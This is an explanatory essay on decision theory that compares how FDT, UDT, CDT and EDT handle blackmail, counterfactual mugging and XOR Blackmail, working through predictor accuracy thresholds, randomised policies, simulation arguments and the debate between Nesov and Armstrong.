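The blackmailer can take advantage of this by asking for less. Rearranging the condition shows that refusing is the better policy only for demands above *d*(1 − *a*)/*a*. A Baron with 99% accuracy could get about 1 from a Countess who chose her policy this way, and one with 75% accuracy could get about 33. Either of them could get almost 100 from a Countess who decided after the threat, if she was sure he would carry it out. Good forecasting helps him choose his victims, but it also reduces their expected loss from a policy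 of refusing.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a ransomware case with a much better forecaster.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* describes an extortionist who can encrypt a company's data and demand $100 for its return. If he attacks a company that refuses, he wastes his work, attracts bad publicity and gets into trouble with the police, so he first predicts what the company will do. His prediction is wrong once in a trillion trillion times. With that error rate, refusing is the better policy unless the data is worth more than 10²⁶ dollars, and the post accepts the rare disaster as a consequence of that policy.

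The post also criticizes thought experiments in which one stake is far larger than the other, such as Schwarz's choice between ruin and paying a blackmailer one dollar, because enormous stakes tempt people to take the safe option out of fear. But lopsided stakes also change which policy is better. If ruin is as bad for the victim as losing a million dollars, a policy of refusing to pay the dollar is better only if the blackmailer mistakenly threatens refusers less than about once in a million times. If the blackmailer errs more often, even someone who chooses by policy should agree with Schwarz that the victim ought to pay.

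Large stakes do not always count against the act that costs more at the time. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver finds someone dying in the desert and takes her to town only if he predicts that she will pay him $1,000 once they arrive. Being left behind would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* uses a version in which the driver mistakes a refuser for a payer 30% of the time, so a policy of refusing is worth 0.7 × (−$1,000,000) = −$700,000. Paying would be the better policy even if he rescued payers only 30.1% of the time.

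If the driver is equally accurate about payers and refusers, he needs to be right only about 50.03% of the time for paying to be the better policy. Mechanical Blackmail involves the same two sums, but the blackmailer has to be right about 99.9% of the time for refusing to be better. This threshold is higher because the blackmailer's victim risks a million dollars to improve her chance of keeping $1,000, whereas the hitchhiker gives up $1,000 to improve her chance of keeping a million.

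### What the accuracy threshold assumes

The threshold assumes that paying ends the matter, refusing always brings the full harm, and a victim who receives no threat loses nothing. It also assumes that the victim knows *a*, *c* and *d*, and that the policy has no other effects, such as giving a refuser a useful reputation or making her miss good bargains. Some of these assumptions are easy to relax. If there is a 5% chance that the Baron will talk even after the Countess has paid, her average loss from paying rises from 10 to 15, and the threshold falls from about 0.91 to 0.87.

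The losses are also measured in utility. Yudkowsky and Soares let dollars stand for utility, but most people would find losing a million dollars more than a thousand times as bad as losing a thousand. For them, the threshold in Mechanical Blackmail is even higher than in the table.

Equal accuracy for payers and refusers is a stronger assumption. A cautious blackmailer may pass over many people who would have paid, to avoid threatening someone who would refuse. If a Baron threatens only 40% of payers and 1% of refusers, and half of all Countesses are refusers, he forecasts correctly only about 70% of the time, well below the threshold of 91%. But a payer loses 4 on average and a refuser loses 1, so refusing is still the better policy. The risk-averse researcher in Counterfactual Blackmail might behave like this. The better policy for the victim depends on the ratio *q*₂/*q*₁, which a single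 figure for accuracy may not show.

The model also allows the victim only two policies, though she could leave the decision to chance. MIRI's *New paper*, which announces Yudkowsky and Soares's work, mentions that FDT can cover such policies by treating a random number as one of the agent's inputs. Suppose the Countess would refuse with a probability of 10%, and the Baron can learn this probability but not the outcome of the draw. If he threatens her, he has a 90% chance of gaining 10 and a 10% chance of losing 100, for an average loss of 1. So he leaves her alone, just as he would if she always refused.

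Refusing only at random also protects the Countess better against the Baron's mistakes. If he threatens her anyway, she loses 19 on average, instead of the 100 she would lose by always refusing. In the Mechanical Blackmail, a victim could deter the blackmailer by refusing at random once in a thousand times, and would lose about $2,000 on average if the letter still came. So "never pay" needn't be the best policy, even when the blackmailer is well informed about the victim's policy. But randomizing works only if the draw is hidden from the blackmailer, because a Baron who could foresee it would threaten the Countess whenever she was going to pay.

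Finally, the model assumes that the blackmailer acts on every forecast, which may not be in his interest. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* treats the predictor as another player, who does whatever is best for him given his prediction. The Baron's best choice depends on how many Countesses refuse. If 10 in every 1,000 do, and he correctly predicts 90% of payers and 90% of refusers, he will predict that 108 of the 1,000 will refuse, but 99 of those would pay. If he threatens all 108, he gains 990 from the payers and loses 900 on the other nine, so he does better to ignore his forecasts and threaten everyone.

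If 500 of the 1,000 are refusers, the Baron predicts that 450 payers and 50 refusers will pay. Threatening these 500 Countesses would gain him 4,500 and lose him 5,000, so he threatens nobody. A Countess's refusal therefore protects her best when many other Countesses would refuse too. When hardly any would, the Baron threatens her whatever her policy is, so both probabilities are 1 and she does better to pay.

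## Counterfactual mugging and the loss of utility in the actual world

If the Baron mistakenly threatens a Countess whose policy is to refuse, she ends up 90 worse off than if she had paid. Her policy may still be a good one, but it benefits the refusers he leaves alone. For her, those benefits exist only in other possible worlds, meaning other ways events could have gone. A thought experiment without a blackmailer is a simpler way to ask whether she should accept a loss in the actual world for the sake of those benefits.

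### Paying after the coin has landed

Vladimir Nesov, a contributor to LessWrong, described the problem in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an imaginary predictor that never lies and never errs, tells a player that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks her for $100. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, provided it predicted that she would have paid after tails. She hadn't heard of the deal before the toss, so she had no chance to commit to paying. She will never meet Omega again, and paying will bring her nothing.

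Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value, in dollars, of

$$0.5 \times (-100) + 0.5 \times 10{,}000 = 4{,}950.$$

A policy of refusing is worth nothing, since Omega then neither collects nor pays. Once the coin has landed tails, however, paying loses $100 and refusing loses nothing. A player who follows CDT or EDT therefore keeps her money, while one who follows UDT hands it over. Followers of all three theories would have wanted to bind themselves to pay if they had known about the deal in advance. Nesov suggests a contract with a third party under which the player loses $1,000 if she refuses Omega.

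Evaluating policies instead of acts isn't enough to make the player pay. If she evaluates the policy "pay after tails" while still using her knowledge that the coin landed tails, the policy is worth −$100, just like the act. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) makes the general point that acting as one would ideally have committed oneself to act requires both choosing a decision rule instead of a single decision and no longer conditioning on what one has observed.

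Nesov's readers looked for everyday versions. In one, a lottery company calls at a woman's house with its last two $100 tickets, one of which will win $10,000. She is out, so her neighbour Bob buys a ticket for her, and it loses. Two readers thought she should repay him, and one noted that the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But she also has a friendship with Bob to protect, and she may want similar favours in future. These are ordinary causal reasons to pay, which Nesov excluded by making the deal unique.

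*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives an equivalent problem that doesn't need Omega. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob understands perfectly how Alice thinks. He states the probability *p* that her card is high, and she loses *p*² dollars. If she draws a low card, she can show it and lose nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that any card she hides is high, and she will lose a dollar each time she draws a high one, or 50 cents on average. If she hides every card, Bob can only say 0.5, and she loses 25 cents each time. So hiding a low card is the better policy, even though showing it would save her 25 cents once she has drawn it.

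### Nesov's account of blackmail

In 2010, Nesov suggested that blackmail has a similar structure. A victim who refuses gives up utility in the actual world to make that world less probable, so that better worlds gain probability. He also put it more simply: a situation is blackmail if the victim wishes it weren't happening and her right response is the one that makes it as improbable as possible. He offered this only as his current guess. The probability he has in mind is the one before the threat, which depends on the victim's policy through the Baron's forecast. (Whether she can be said to control a forecast that he has already made is a further question.)

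The value of a policy *π* is a sum over the possible worlds *w*:

$$V(\pi) = \sum_w P(w \mid \pi)\, U(w, \pi)$$

Here $P(w \mid \pi)$ is the probability of world $w$ for someone with policy $\pi$, and $U(w, \pi)$ is her utility in that world. Giving something up in one world can increase the sum by raising utility in another world or by changing the probabilities. In counterfactual mugging, the player's policy of paying $100 raises her utility in the heads world. In blackmail, the Countess's policy of refusing raises the probability of the world without a threat. The table compares the two, with a Baron whose accuracy is 0.95.

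| World | Probability if her policy is to pay | Probability if her policy is to refuse | What a payer gets | What a refuser gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mugging: tails | 0.5 | 0.5 | −$100 | $0 |
| Mugging: heads | 0.5 | 0.5 | $10,000 | $0 |
| Blackmail: threat | 0.95 | 0.05 | −10 | −100 |
| Blackmail: no threat | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

For the Countess, a policy of paying is worth 0.95 × (−10) = −9.5, and a policy of refusing is worth 0.05 × (−100) = −5. If she is threatened, she loses 90 more by refusing than by paying, but a policy of refusing makes the threat much less likely. Suppose a hundred Countesses switch from paying to refusing. On average, the Baron then threatens five of them instead of 95. The 90 who are no longer threatened avoid losing 10 each, or 900 in total. The five who are still threatened lose an extra 90 each, or 450 in total. The combined loss of all hundred falls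 from 950 to 500.

Omega offers a far better bargain than the Baron. If a hundred players switch from refusing Omega to paying, about half of them lose $100 each and the rest gain $10,000 each, so together they gain about $100 for every dollar they lose. The Countesses save only two units of utility for every unit they give up. They also need a much more accurate predictor. If Omega were right about payers and refusers with probability *a*, a policy of paying would be worth 5,000*a* − 50 dollars and a policy of refusing 5,000(1 − *a*), so paying would be better whenever *a* was above 0.505. The corresponding threshold for the Baron is about 0.91.

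Against a perfect Baron, a policy of refusing is worth 0 and a policy of paying is worth −10. Refusers suffer the loss they were prepared to accept only when the Baron makes a mistake, so with a perfect Baron they never suffer it. But even a perfect Omega takes $100 from half of all payers, because its skill at forecasting has no effect on the coin.

### Armstrong's objection

Armstrong, who had published *The Blackmail Equation* earlier that year, replied that Nesov's description was too broad because it also fitted the blackmailer. A man who threatens to set off nuclear weapons that would doom both himself and his victim also accepts a terrible outcome in the possible world where his victim defies him, to make that world less likely. Armstrong thought the description would also fit many ordinary negotiations.

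With suitable numbers, the Baron's case fits this pattern exactly. Suppose that 95% of Countesses would pay a Baron who was sure to carry out his threat, but only 5% would pay one who would back down. If he commits himself, he loses 100 in the world where the Countess refuses, but the probability of that world falls from 0.95 to 0.05. If she pays, he gets 10 either way. A threat he would carry out is therefore worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 to him, and an empty threat is worth 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. He gives up utility in one world to make a better one more likely, just as Nesov said the victim does.

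Nesov answered that Armstrong had left some possibilities out of the game. The blackmailer could also decide not to threaten anyone, which changes how much utility he gets in the other worlds. On Nesov's account, a victim must be able to change only the probabilities of those worlds. When Armstrong pressed him with the nuclear case, Nesov added that the option of not threatening remains relevant even after a threat has failed, because the blackmailer can still ask whether he should have been someone who makes threats. Armstrong then asked for a toy model that was certainly blackmail by Nesov's definition, so that he could compare it with other situations. Nesov didn't give one, replying that simple blackmail was certainly blackmail and that he didn't see why Armstrong was asking.

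The Countess and the Baron can serve as an example. If he doesn't threaten her, she gets 0 whether her policy is to pay or to refuse, so her policy affects only the probability of that world. The Baron's policy can also change his payoff, since he would get 0 instead of 10 from a Countess who would have paid if he never made a threat. Nesov was therefore right that the two control different things.

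But the difference depends on the Baron having that extra choice. Suppose his late father left instructions for a lawyer to send the threat, so the Baron decides only whether to expose the Countess if she refuses. His policy now affects the probability that she pays, but not what he gets if she does. The Baron, who collects the money, then meets Nesov's condition as well as the Countess does.

The condition can also exclude real victims. If a Countess who never gives in also misses good bargains elsewhere, her policy changes what she gets in the world without a threat. The Baron's letter is still blackmail, so Nesov's reply fails to distinguish victims from blackmailers.

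Armstrong's remark about negotiations is right too. A buyer might value a horse at 70 but refuse to pay more than 50 because sellers can often predict what she will accept. If a seller wrongly predicts that she will pay 60 and asks for it, she gives up a gain of 10. Her policy makes that price less likely and doesn't change what she gains if a seller asks for less. This fits Nesov's description, but nobody is blackmailing her. To exclude her case, he would need an account of the default against which a proposal counts as harmful, which he had been looking for when the discussion began. His proposal explains how refusing can be worthwhile better than it defines blackmail.

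### A coin and a Baron

Omega's coin would land tails half the time even if everyone resolved to pay, but the Baron would have more reason to send threats if every Countess resolved to pay him. His aims matter because they make his threats depend on her policy. Suppose instead that he tosses a coin to decide whether to threaten her, and always carries out the threat if she refuses. A policy of paying is then worth −5 and a policy of refusing −50, so even a Countess who weighs every possible world should pay. Conversely, a machine with no aims could be set to threaten only people who would pay, and refusing would work as well against it as against a Baron who predicts equally accurately.

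Readers of *The Blackmail Equation* argued about whether it matters who commits first. One took Schelling's view that once the Baron has committed himself, it is too late for the Countess to do the same. Another answered with counterfactual mugging. Omega's coin might have landed a thousand years ago, before the player had decided anything, and in that sense the coin was "committed" first. If the player should still pay Omega, then the order of events can't be the whole reason for the Countess to pay the Baron.

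That answer rebuts anyone who would pay Omega but thinks the Countess must give in simply because the Baron moved first. It doesn't show that she should refuse. If the Baron committed himself without considering whether she would pay, her policy of refusing couldn't have made his threat any less likely, just as the player's policy couldn't have affected a coin that landed a thousand years ago. Refusing him would leave her 90 worse off.

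### Why weigh a world that isn't actual?

A player who has just seen the coin land tails can accept this arithmetic and still ask why she should care about heads. A reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* asks her to imagine that the coin lands heads and Omega tells her it would have given her $10,000 if she weren't the sort of person who refuses to pay after tails. She would wish she were a different sort of person. Since the two results were equally likely, she should want to be someone who pays, and the reader concludes that she has to pay when the time comes. Parfit would have rejected this last step, since he thought a disposition could be rational to acquire and still irrational to act on.

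Supporters of paying also point out that payers do better on average, but that average includes the heads world, and the dispute is over whether that world should count. They can reply that considering only the tails world also assumes the conclusion. People work out how to make decisions in advance, while heads and tails are both possible, and from that standpoint paying is better. A CDT agent reaches the same conclusion about a mugging that is still in the future. Soares and Fallenstein say that choosing by policy is essentially what CDT would recommend to prevent "optimization target drift", in which an agent at first tries to do well across all the worlds that might be actual, and later only in those that its observations haven't ruled out.

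Suppose a player had never thought about such deals until Omega asked for her money. The argument gives her a good reason to become someone who pays from now on, but she can do that after keeping the $100. Similarly, a Countess who first hears of UDT on the day the Baron's letter arrives could argue that she can pay him and start refusing threats afterwards.

Nesov asked whether giving up $100 for a purely counterfactual benefit is an example of "winning", alluding to Yudkowsky's slogan that rational agents should win. Yudkowsky had used the slogan to defend choices that look irrational by the usual rules. Here, the answer depends on whether winning is judged over the whole gamble, which favors paying, or only by what happens after tails, which favors refusing.

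If the player cares directly about what happens to her counterparts in other possible worlds, paying is a kind of generosity towards them. But it seems consistent to care only about what actually happens, and a player who does so needs some other reason to pay.

Omega's method of prediction might give the player a reason to pay. If Omega predicts people by simulating them, a simulated player might be just as convinced as a real one that the coin had landed tails. By paying, she would lose no real money and could win the real player $10,000. A player who cares about the real one should therefore pay if she thinks there is more than about a 1% chance that she is in a simulation run after heads. The same argument gives the Countess a much weaker reason to refuse. If she is the Baron's simulation, her refusal saves the real Countess 10, but if she is real, she loses 90 by refusing, so she would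 have to be more than 90% sure that she was the simulation. In both cases the argument also fails to address the original problem, because it relies on ordinary uncertainty about whether one is real or simulated. A player who was certain of being real would still have no reason to pay.

The *Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma* is a symmetrical version of the mugging in which the case for paying doesn't depend on averaging over the two results of the coin toss. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives the player $10,000 if it predicts that she would have paid after the other result. Someone who always pays ends up with $9,900 either way, and someone who always refuses ends up with nothing, so a player who ignores the result that didn't occur does worse in the actual world.

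Even so, she might get the $9,900 without caring about the other world. If she is sure that she would act the same way after either result, then paying now is evidence that she would have paid in the other case, and that Omega will reward her. This inference is weaker if Omega asks for $200 after tails, because paying $100 after heads wouldn't show that she would have paid $200. In Nesov's original problem, though, the player who sees tails gets nothing back.

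If the Baron predicts perfectly, every refuser ends up 10 better off than every payer, so, as in the symmetrical version, nobody has to lose for the sake of a counterpart. If his accuracy is 0.95, five refusers in a hundred are threatened anyway, which puts them in the position of the player who sees tails. They also give up much more than she does, relative to what their policy could have saved them. A player might hesitate to let Omega cut off her hand after tails, even if her willingness to do so would have saved her life after heads. The threatened Countess accepts ruin for a policy that would have saved her only a payment of 10 if it had worked.

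### Which earlier beliefs?

A player who agrees to set aside what she has learned still has to decide how much of it to set aside. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) discusses the source of the two probabilities of 0.5, which is Omega's statement that the coin was fair. But the player hears about the toss and its result together, so there may never have been a time when she knew about the deal and thought heads and tails equally likely. The $4,950 value of paying is calculated from beliefs she *would* have held if Omega had told her about the deal sooner.

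Going back further creates another difficulty. A reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* invented No-mega, an equally honest predictor that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega, and nothing to anyone who would have paid. Suppose a player will meet No-mega with probability *p* and Omega otherwise. A policy of paying Omega is worth 4,950(1 − *p*), and a policy of refusing is worth 10,000*p*, so paying is better only if *p* is below about 33%. (A reader who did this sum got 9/29, or about 31%, by using a loss of $1,000 instead of $100.)

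Another reader objected that once Omega has appeared, its existence is certain, while No-mega is still very unlikely. But this treats Omega's appearance as evidence, and a UDT agent is not supposed to update on observations. A better reply is that a UDT agent can plan different actions for different situations. She can estimate in advance how likely she is to meet Omega and how likely a hidden No-mega is to reward people for refusing. If she thinks some other hidden predictor is just as likely to reward people for paying, these two possibilities cancel out, and paying Omega is still the better policy. Her answer then depends on how likely she thinks various imaginary predictors are, and it is hard to see what evidence could settle that.

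Joe Carlsmith, who is otherwise sympathetic to choices that CDT forbids, writes in *Can you control the past?* that it is "extremely unclear what epistemic position you should evaluate policies from". According to *Embedded Agency*, UDT makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation. Real people can't do this, and many blackmail victims haven't considered how they would respond to a threat until they receive one.

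One way around the problem is to do without an earlier self. The player sets aside only the fact that distinguishes her from her counterpart in the other world, here the result of the toss. She uses everything they both know to choose a policy for the two of them, then applies it to the result she actually saw. The Countess would set aside the fact that the Baron has threatened her. She can keep what she knows about his accuracy and how bad exposure would be, so refusing is worth −5 and paying −9.5, even if she made no plans before the letter came.

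But people can disagree about which facts the counterparts share. Suppose Omega uses the 10,000th digit of pi instead of a coin, counting an odd digit as heads and an even one as tails. A player who doesn't know the digit may treat odd and even as equally likely and decide to pay. If she then works out that the digit is even, she may object that it could never have been odd, so she was never going to receive $10,000. Her counterpart could have done the same calculation, which suggests that they both know the digit and that she should keep her money. Yet before doing the calculation, she would have wanted to bind herself to pay.

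The Countess has a similar choice if she knows exactly how the Baron made his forecast and can work out that he was bound to threaten her. She can set that knowledge aside and evaluate refusing by his usual accuracy. If she uses it, the threat has a probability of 1 whether her policy is to pay or to refuse, and paying is better by 90.

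## Whether the victim's choice controls whether the threat is made

The case for refusing the Baron rests on the claim that a policy of refusing makes his threat less likely. But by the time the Countess reads his letter, he has already made his forecast and sent the threat, and she can't change either. Whether her choice still controls them depends on what "control" means, and decision theorists have used the word in at least three senses.

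### Cause, evidence and computation

In the most familiar sense, a choice controls an event by causing it. If the Countess refuses, she may cause her own exposure, but she can't cause the Baron's forecast, because he made it before she chose.

A choice can also be evidence of an earlier event. If the Baron predicts correctly 95% of the time, someone who learns that a certain Countess would refuse him should think it unlikely that he threatened her. Any correlation can provide this kind of evidence. For example, taking an aspirin is evidence of having had a headache.

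Yudkowsky and Soares add a third sense, which they call subjunctive dependence. Suppose two calculators on opposite sides of the world both work out 6288 + 1048. Someone who sees 7336 on one can be fairly sure that the other shows it too. Neither calculator affects the other, but both displays depend on the answer to the same sum. If the Baron makes his forecast by working through the Countess's reasoning, his forecast and her choice are related in the same way. He may make mistakes, as a faulty calculator would, but they only weaken the dependence.

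Two things can depend on the same computation without having a common cause. If humans and aliens had discovered arithmetic independently, their calculators would still agree. Correlation alone isn't enough for subjunctive dependence. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris wouldn't have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo. Yudkowsky and Soares treat ordinary causation as a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, a scribe who copies down what the Paris calculator displays would have written something else if the display had been different.

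The three senses matter even before the Countess opens her post. Suppose the Baron has made his forecast, with an accuracy of 0.95, and has already posted a threat or decided not to. The Countess must now tell her banker whether to pay any demand that arrives. Under CDT, the probability of a threat is a fixed number *q*. Telling him to pay loses her 10*q* on average and telling him to refuse loses her 100*q*, so she tells him to pay. Under EDT, telling him to refuse is evidence that there is no threat. Refusing has an expected utility of −5 and paying has −9.5, so she tells him to refuse. An FDT agent also tells him to refuse, because the Baron's forecast depends on her reasoning.

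Like Eve, the EDT agent pays once she has opened a threatening letter. Before looking at her post, she would therefore give up as much as 4.5 to have the banker deal with it without her reading it. (Yudkowsky and Soares similarly describe an EDT agent who would pay for a blindfold.) An FDT agent refuses to pay the blackmailer whether or not she has looked.

### What an FDT agent imagines changing

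Yudkowsky and Soares represent an agent's beliefs as a graph, with an arrow from each fact to whatever depends on it. Carl, their CDT agent, changes his act in this graph, and no arrow leads from his act to the blackmailer's forecast. Fiona, who follows FDT, changes the output of her decision procedure, which has arrows to both her act and the forecast.

In symbols, the two agents choose

$$\text{Carl:}\quad \arg\max_a\; \mathbb{E}\big(V \mid do(\text{Act}=a),\ \text{Obs}=x\big)$$

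$$\text{Fiona:}\quad \arg\max_a\; \mathbb{E}\big(V \mid do(\text{FDT}(P,G,x)=a)\big)$$

where *V* is utility, *x* is what the agent has observed, *P* is her probabilities and *G* is her graph. The operator *do* stands for setting a variable and recalculating whatever depends on it. Because Fiona doesn't condition on the letter's arrival, it is one of the things she recalculates.

Fiona reasons this way without believing in backward causation. She accepts the same physics as Carl and thinks her procedure has one output for a given input, whether she works it out today or the blackmailer worked it out last week. Levinstein and Soares likewise treat different implementations of the same function as having identical results, even in imagined situations.

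Carl, by contrast, has to imagine that even a perfect predictor would be wrong about him. Yudkowsky and Soares think Death in Damascus shows why this is a serious fault. A man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death will come for him tomorrow, having perfectly predicted which city he will be in. Fleeing to Aleppo costs the equivalent of $1,000, and surviving would be worth $1,000,000. Fiona stays in Damascus because Death will be wherever she goes. Carl imagines changing city while Death's plans stay fixed, so he would rather leave whenever he expects to stay, and rather stay whenever he expects to leave.

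Someone offers Carl, for $1, a truly random coin that even Death can't predict. Tossing it to choose a city would give him a 50% chance of surviving. Carl turns it down because he calculates as if he already had at least that chance, although he believes he is certain to die without the coin. Schwarz was not persuaded by such cases and replied that most defenders of CDT don't agree that the theory gets them wrong.

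He was less sure about an example without a predictor, which came from the comments on his post. Three pilots control a plane by majority vote, and all of them reason from the same data. There is a tiny chance that cosmic rays have affected one of them, in which case it would be better to divert to the nearest airport. A pilot's vote matters only if the other two disagree, which suggests that something is wrong, so CDT seems to recommend voting to divert. All three then vote that way, and the plane diverts even when nothing is wrong. Schwarz's intuition was that they should vote to carry on, and he called the result "at first glance, perplexing". No pilot's vote causes another's, but the pilots seem to have a good reason to take the agreement between their votes into account. EDT also lets them do so, so the example doesn't show whether that agreement matters as evidence or because the pilots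 share a computation.

### XOR Blackmail

An example that does separate them is XOR Blackmail, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Soares and Fallenstein. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy but honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. He then predicts whether she would pay him $1,000 after receiving a letter in which he explains what he has done. He sends the letter only if exactly one of two things is true: she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and won't pay. ("XOR" is a programmer's term for "exactly one of the two".)

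In *termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky objects to the name "blackmail" because people don't normally use it for a case like this, where the predictor didn't put the termites there and doesn't threaten to do anything. Without a threat, it is easier to see what the homeowner's choice controls.

| Policy | No termites | Termites |
|---|---|---|
| Pay if the letter comes | Letter comes; she loses $1,000 | No letter; she loses $1,000,000 |
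| Refuse if the letter comes | No letter; she loses nothing | Letter comes; she loses $1,000,000 |

A policy of paying changes when the letter arrives, but not whether there are termites. If the probability of termites is *t*, this policy costs her $1,000 × (1 − *t*) more on average than refusing. For example, if *t* is 1% and there are a hundred such houses, 99 owners would receive the letter and pay if they all had a policy of paying, but only one would receive it if they all had a policy of refusing.

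Eve, the EDT agent, pays. Given that the letter has come, paying would mean that she has no termites and refusing would mean that she has them, so she compares a loss of $1,000 with a loss of $1,000,000. The predictor doesn't need to be very accurate. In MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*, an exchange between Soares and an anonymous correspondent, Soares suggests that 51% accuracy would probably be enough if the stakes were far enough apart. If termites are as likely as not and the predictor is right 51% of the time, Eve thinks termites are 49% likely if she pays and 51% likely if she refuses. That difference is worth $20,000 to her, so she still pays the $1,000.

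Supporters of EDT can often avoid such results by pointing out that an agent who knows her own motives learns nothing more from her act. Someone who already knows that she craves cigarettes, for instance, gets no further evidence about her health by smoking one. But this defence fails here because Eve, even if she knows that she is going to pay, would still regard a refusal as proof of termites. She keeps her money only if she is so certain of refusing that she can't condition on paying.

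Carl refuses because whether he has termites was settled before he decided, so paying can't get rid of them. Fiona refuses because the termites don't depend on her decision procedure, though she thinks the letter does. Suppose both have termites and have received the letter. If asked what would have happened had he paid, Carl would say that he would still have received the letter and would have been $1,000 poorer. Fiona would say that if she had paid, the letter wouldn't have come, but she would still have had termites.

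The philosopher David Lewis complained that an EDT agent follows an irrational policy of "managing the news". In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) agree with him but think he was wrong to use Newcomb's problem as his example. In that problem, a predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if she expected the player to leave behind $1,000 in an open one. EDT and FDT agents both leave the $1,000. The contents of the closed box depend on a prediction of the player's reasoning, so leaving the $1,000 needn't be an attempt to manage the news. XOR Blackmail is stronger evidence for Lewis's complaint, because the homeowner's reasoning has no bearing on whether the house has termites.

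Soares and Fallenstein describe a more expensive version, Evidential Blackmail. An artificial agent has invested in a company and thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who can predict the agent perfectly finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher then asks for $100 million on the same terms as in the letter about termites. In millions of dollars, the expected losses are

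$$\text{Payer: } 0.004 \times 150 + 0.996 \times 100 = 100.2$$

$$\text{Refuser: } 0.004 \times 150 = 0.6$$

An EDT agent pays when the message comes because it would rather lose $100 million than $150 million. The expected loss from a scandal was only $0.6 million, and paying doesn't reduce that risk.

### When the threat has already arrived

Refusing doesn't make the homeowner worse off, whether or not she has termites, but it may ruin the Countess. To reason as Fiona does, the Countess has to consider a world in which she was never threatened, even though she has already received the threat.

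Nesov made this problem as hard as he could in his 2010 discussion of blackmail. He asked readers to assume that the victim has already seen the threat and can't negotiate, and that it was logically impossible for the blackmailer not to threaten her, although she can't prove this. He argued that a world without the threat is then no more available to her than one in which the Flying Spaghetti Monster gives her $1,000, and asked why she should consider the first and ignore the second.

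A reader answered that if she had convincingly committed to refusing, the blackmailer would have left her alone, but no commitment of hers could have created the monster. This sensible answer fits the idea of subjunctive dependence. Nesov wanted to know which formal feature of the problem justified treating the two cases differently, which is close to asking how Fiona knows where to put the arrows in her graph.

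Soares explains the difficulty using ordinary choices. A deterministic program that compares several actions will output only one of them, so given a complete description of the program and its surroundings, it would be contradictory for it to output any other. Soares thinks the comparison is still useful, because people write such programs so that outputting a bad action will be contradictory, just as they write tax software so that it can't consistently do anything except calculate the tax.

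In his example, an agent chooses between $1 and $100. She is told that she takes the $100 only if a cosmic ray has struck her brain, in which case she will need a $1,000 check-up. Eve accepts this and takes the $1, so the statement remains true. Carl and Fiona take the $100 anyway, which makes it false. An agent therefore shouldn't treat every statement about her own behaviour as a fixed fact she must adapt to.

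The same reasoning applies to Nesov's assumption that the threat was inevitable. Suppose the Baron is a perfect predictor who threatens only people who would pay. Then the assumption is true only if the Countess's procedure outputs "pay". But the threat might instead have been inevitable because the Baron threatens everybody, in which case refusing would leave her 90 worse off with no benefit. She can't tell which is true just from knowing that the threat was inevitable.

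Soares argues that it makes sense to plan a response to a letter that a refuser would never receive. To find out what the Countess would do, the predictor has to imagine her receiving the letter, without yet knowing whether that situation is consistent. If the imagined Countess refuses, the real one gets no letter. In Soares's words, "forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked". Levinstein compared this to backward induction, which also covers positions that rational players never reach.

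The correspondent accepted that following FDT is best when judged in advance, but thought that someone who cares about her own life from now on should do whatever is best given what she has learned. Soares conceded that once a problem had begun, no argument would persuade a true CDT agent otherwise.

Soares's argument about contradictions also works less well for the Countess than for the homeowner. If the Baron is right only 95% of the time, a Countess who refuses his threat creates no contradiction, because he may have predicted her wrongly. Soares notes that his conclusion about the termite case still holds when predictions can be wrong, and this is true because paying never helps the homeowner. But a wrong prediction can ruin the Countess, so whether she should refuse still depends on how accurate the Baron is.

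### Could the victim be a simulation?

The simulation argument for paying Omega may also apply to a threat that has already arrived. Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, argues that whenever someone predicts our actions by simulating us, we can't be sure we aren't in the simulation, because if we could tell, the simulation would fail to predict our actions. He thinks this makes people's reasoning "more updateless", since they don't yet know where they are in the problem.

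A CDT Countess refuses on these grounds only if she is more than 90% sure that she is the simulation, and how sure she can be depends on what she expects to do. Suppose the Baron runs one perfect simulation of each Countess receiving his letter, and sends a real letter only if the simulated Countess pays. Then half of the payers who see a letter are simulations, so a Countess who expects to pay should think it 50% likely that she is one. This is below 90%, so she pays. But the only refusers who see a letter are simulations. If she is certain that she will refuse, she can conclude that she is a simulation, and then refusing is best. Either expectation leads her to act as she expected, and CDT alone doesn't determine which one she should have.

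An EDT Countess has an easier choice. If she refuses, the real Countess never receives a threat and loses nothing, but if she pays, the real Countess loses 10. So the possibility that she is a simulation gives her a reason to refuse even after she has seen the letter.

In 2020, a reader passed on to Schwarz a related objection from a LessWrong user called dxu. dxu argued that the description of a blackmail case leaves open whether "you" are the real victim or a hypothetical one, and that your decision settles it, because someone who pays is almost certainly real and someone who refuses is probably only hypothetical. Schwarz replied that he was sure he was the real version of himself, and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical.

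His reply is convincing unless the blackmailer's method creates someone who could have the victim's thoughts. If the Baron relies on gossip and a page of notes, he doesn't create a copy of the Countess, so she needn't wonder whether she is a copy. But the Baron's forecast might still follow her reasoning closely enough to depend on the same computation as her decision. If it does, and she follows FDT, she would refuse even if she knew that she was real.

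### Supposing something impossible

To work out what depends on her decision procedure, an FDT agent has to suppose that the procedure had a different output. If it outputs "refuse" for a given input, that is a mathematical fact, so supposing that it outputs "pay" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason from such suppositions, and they call this FDT's main drawback compared with CDT.

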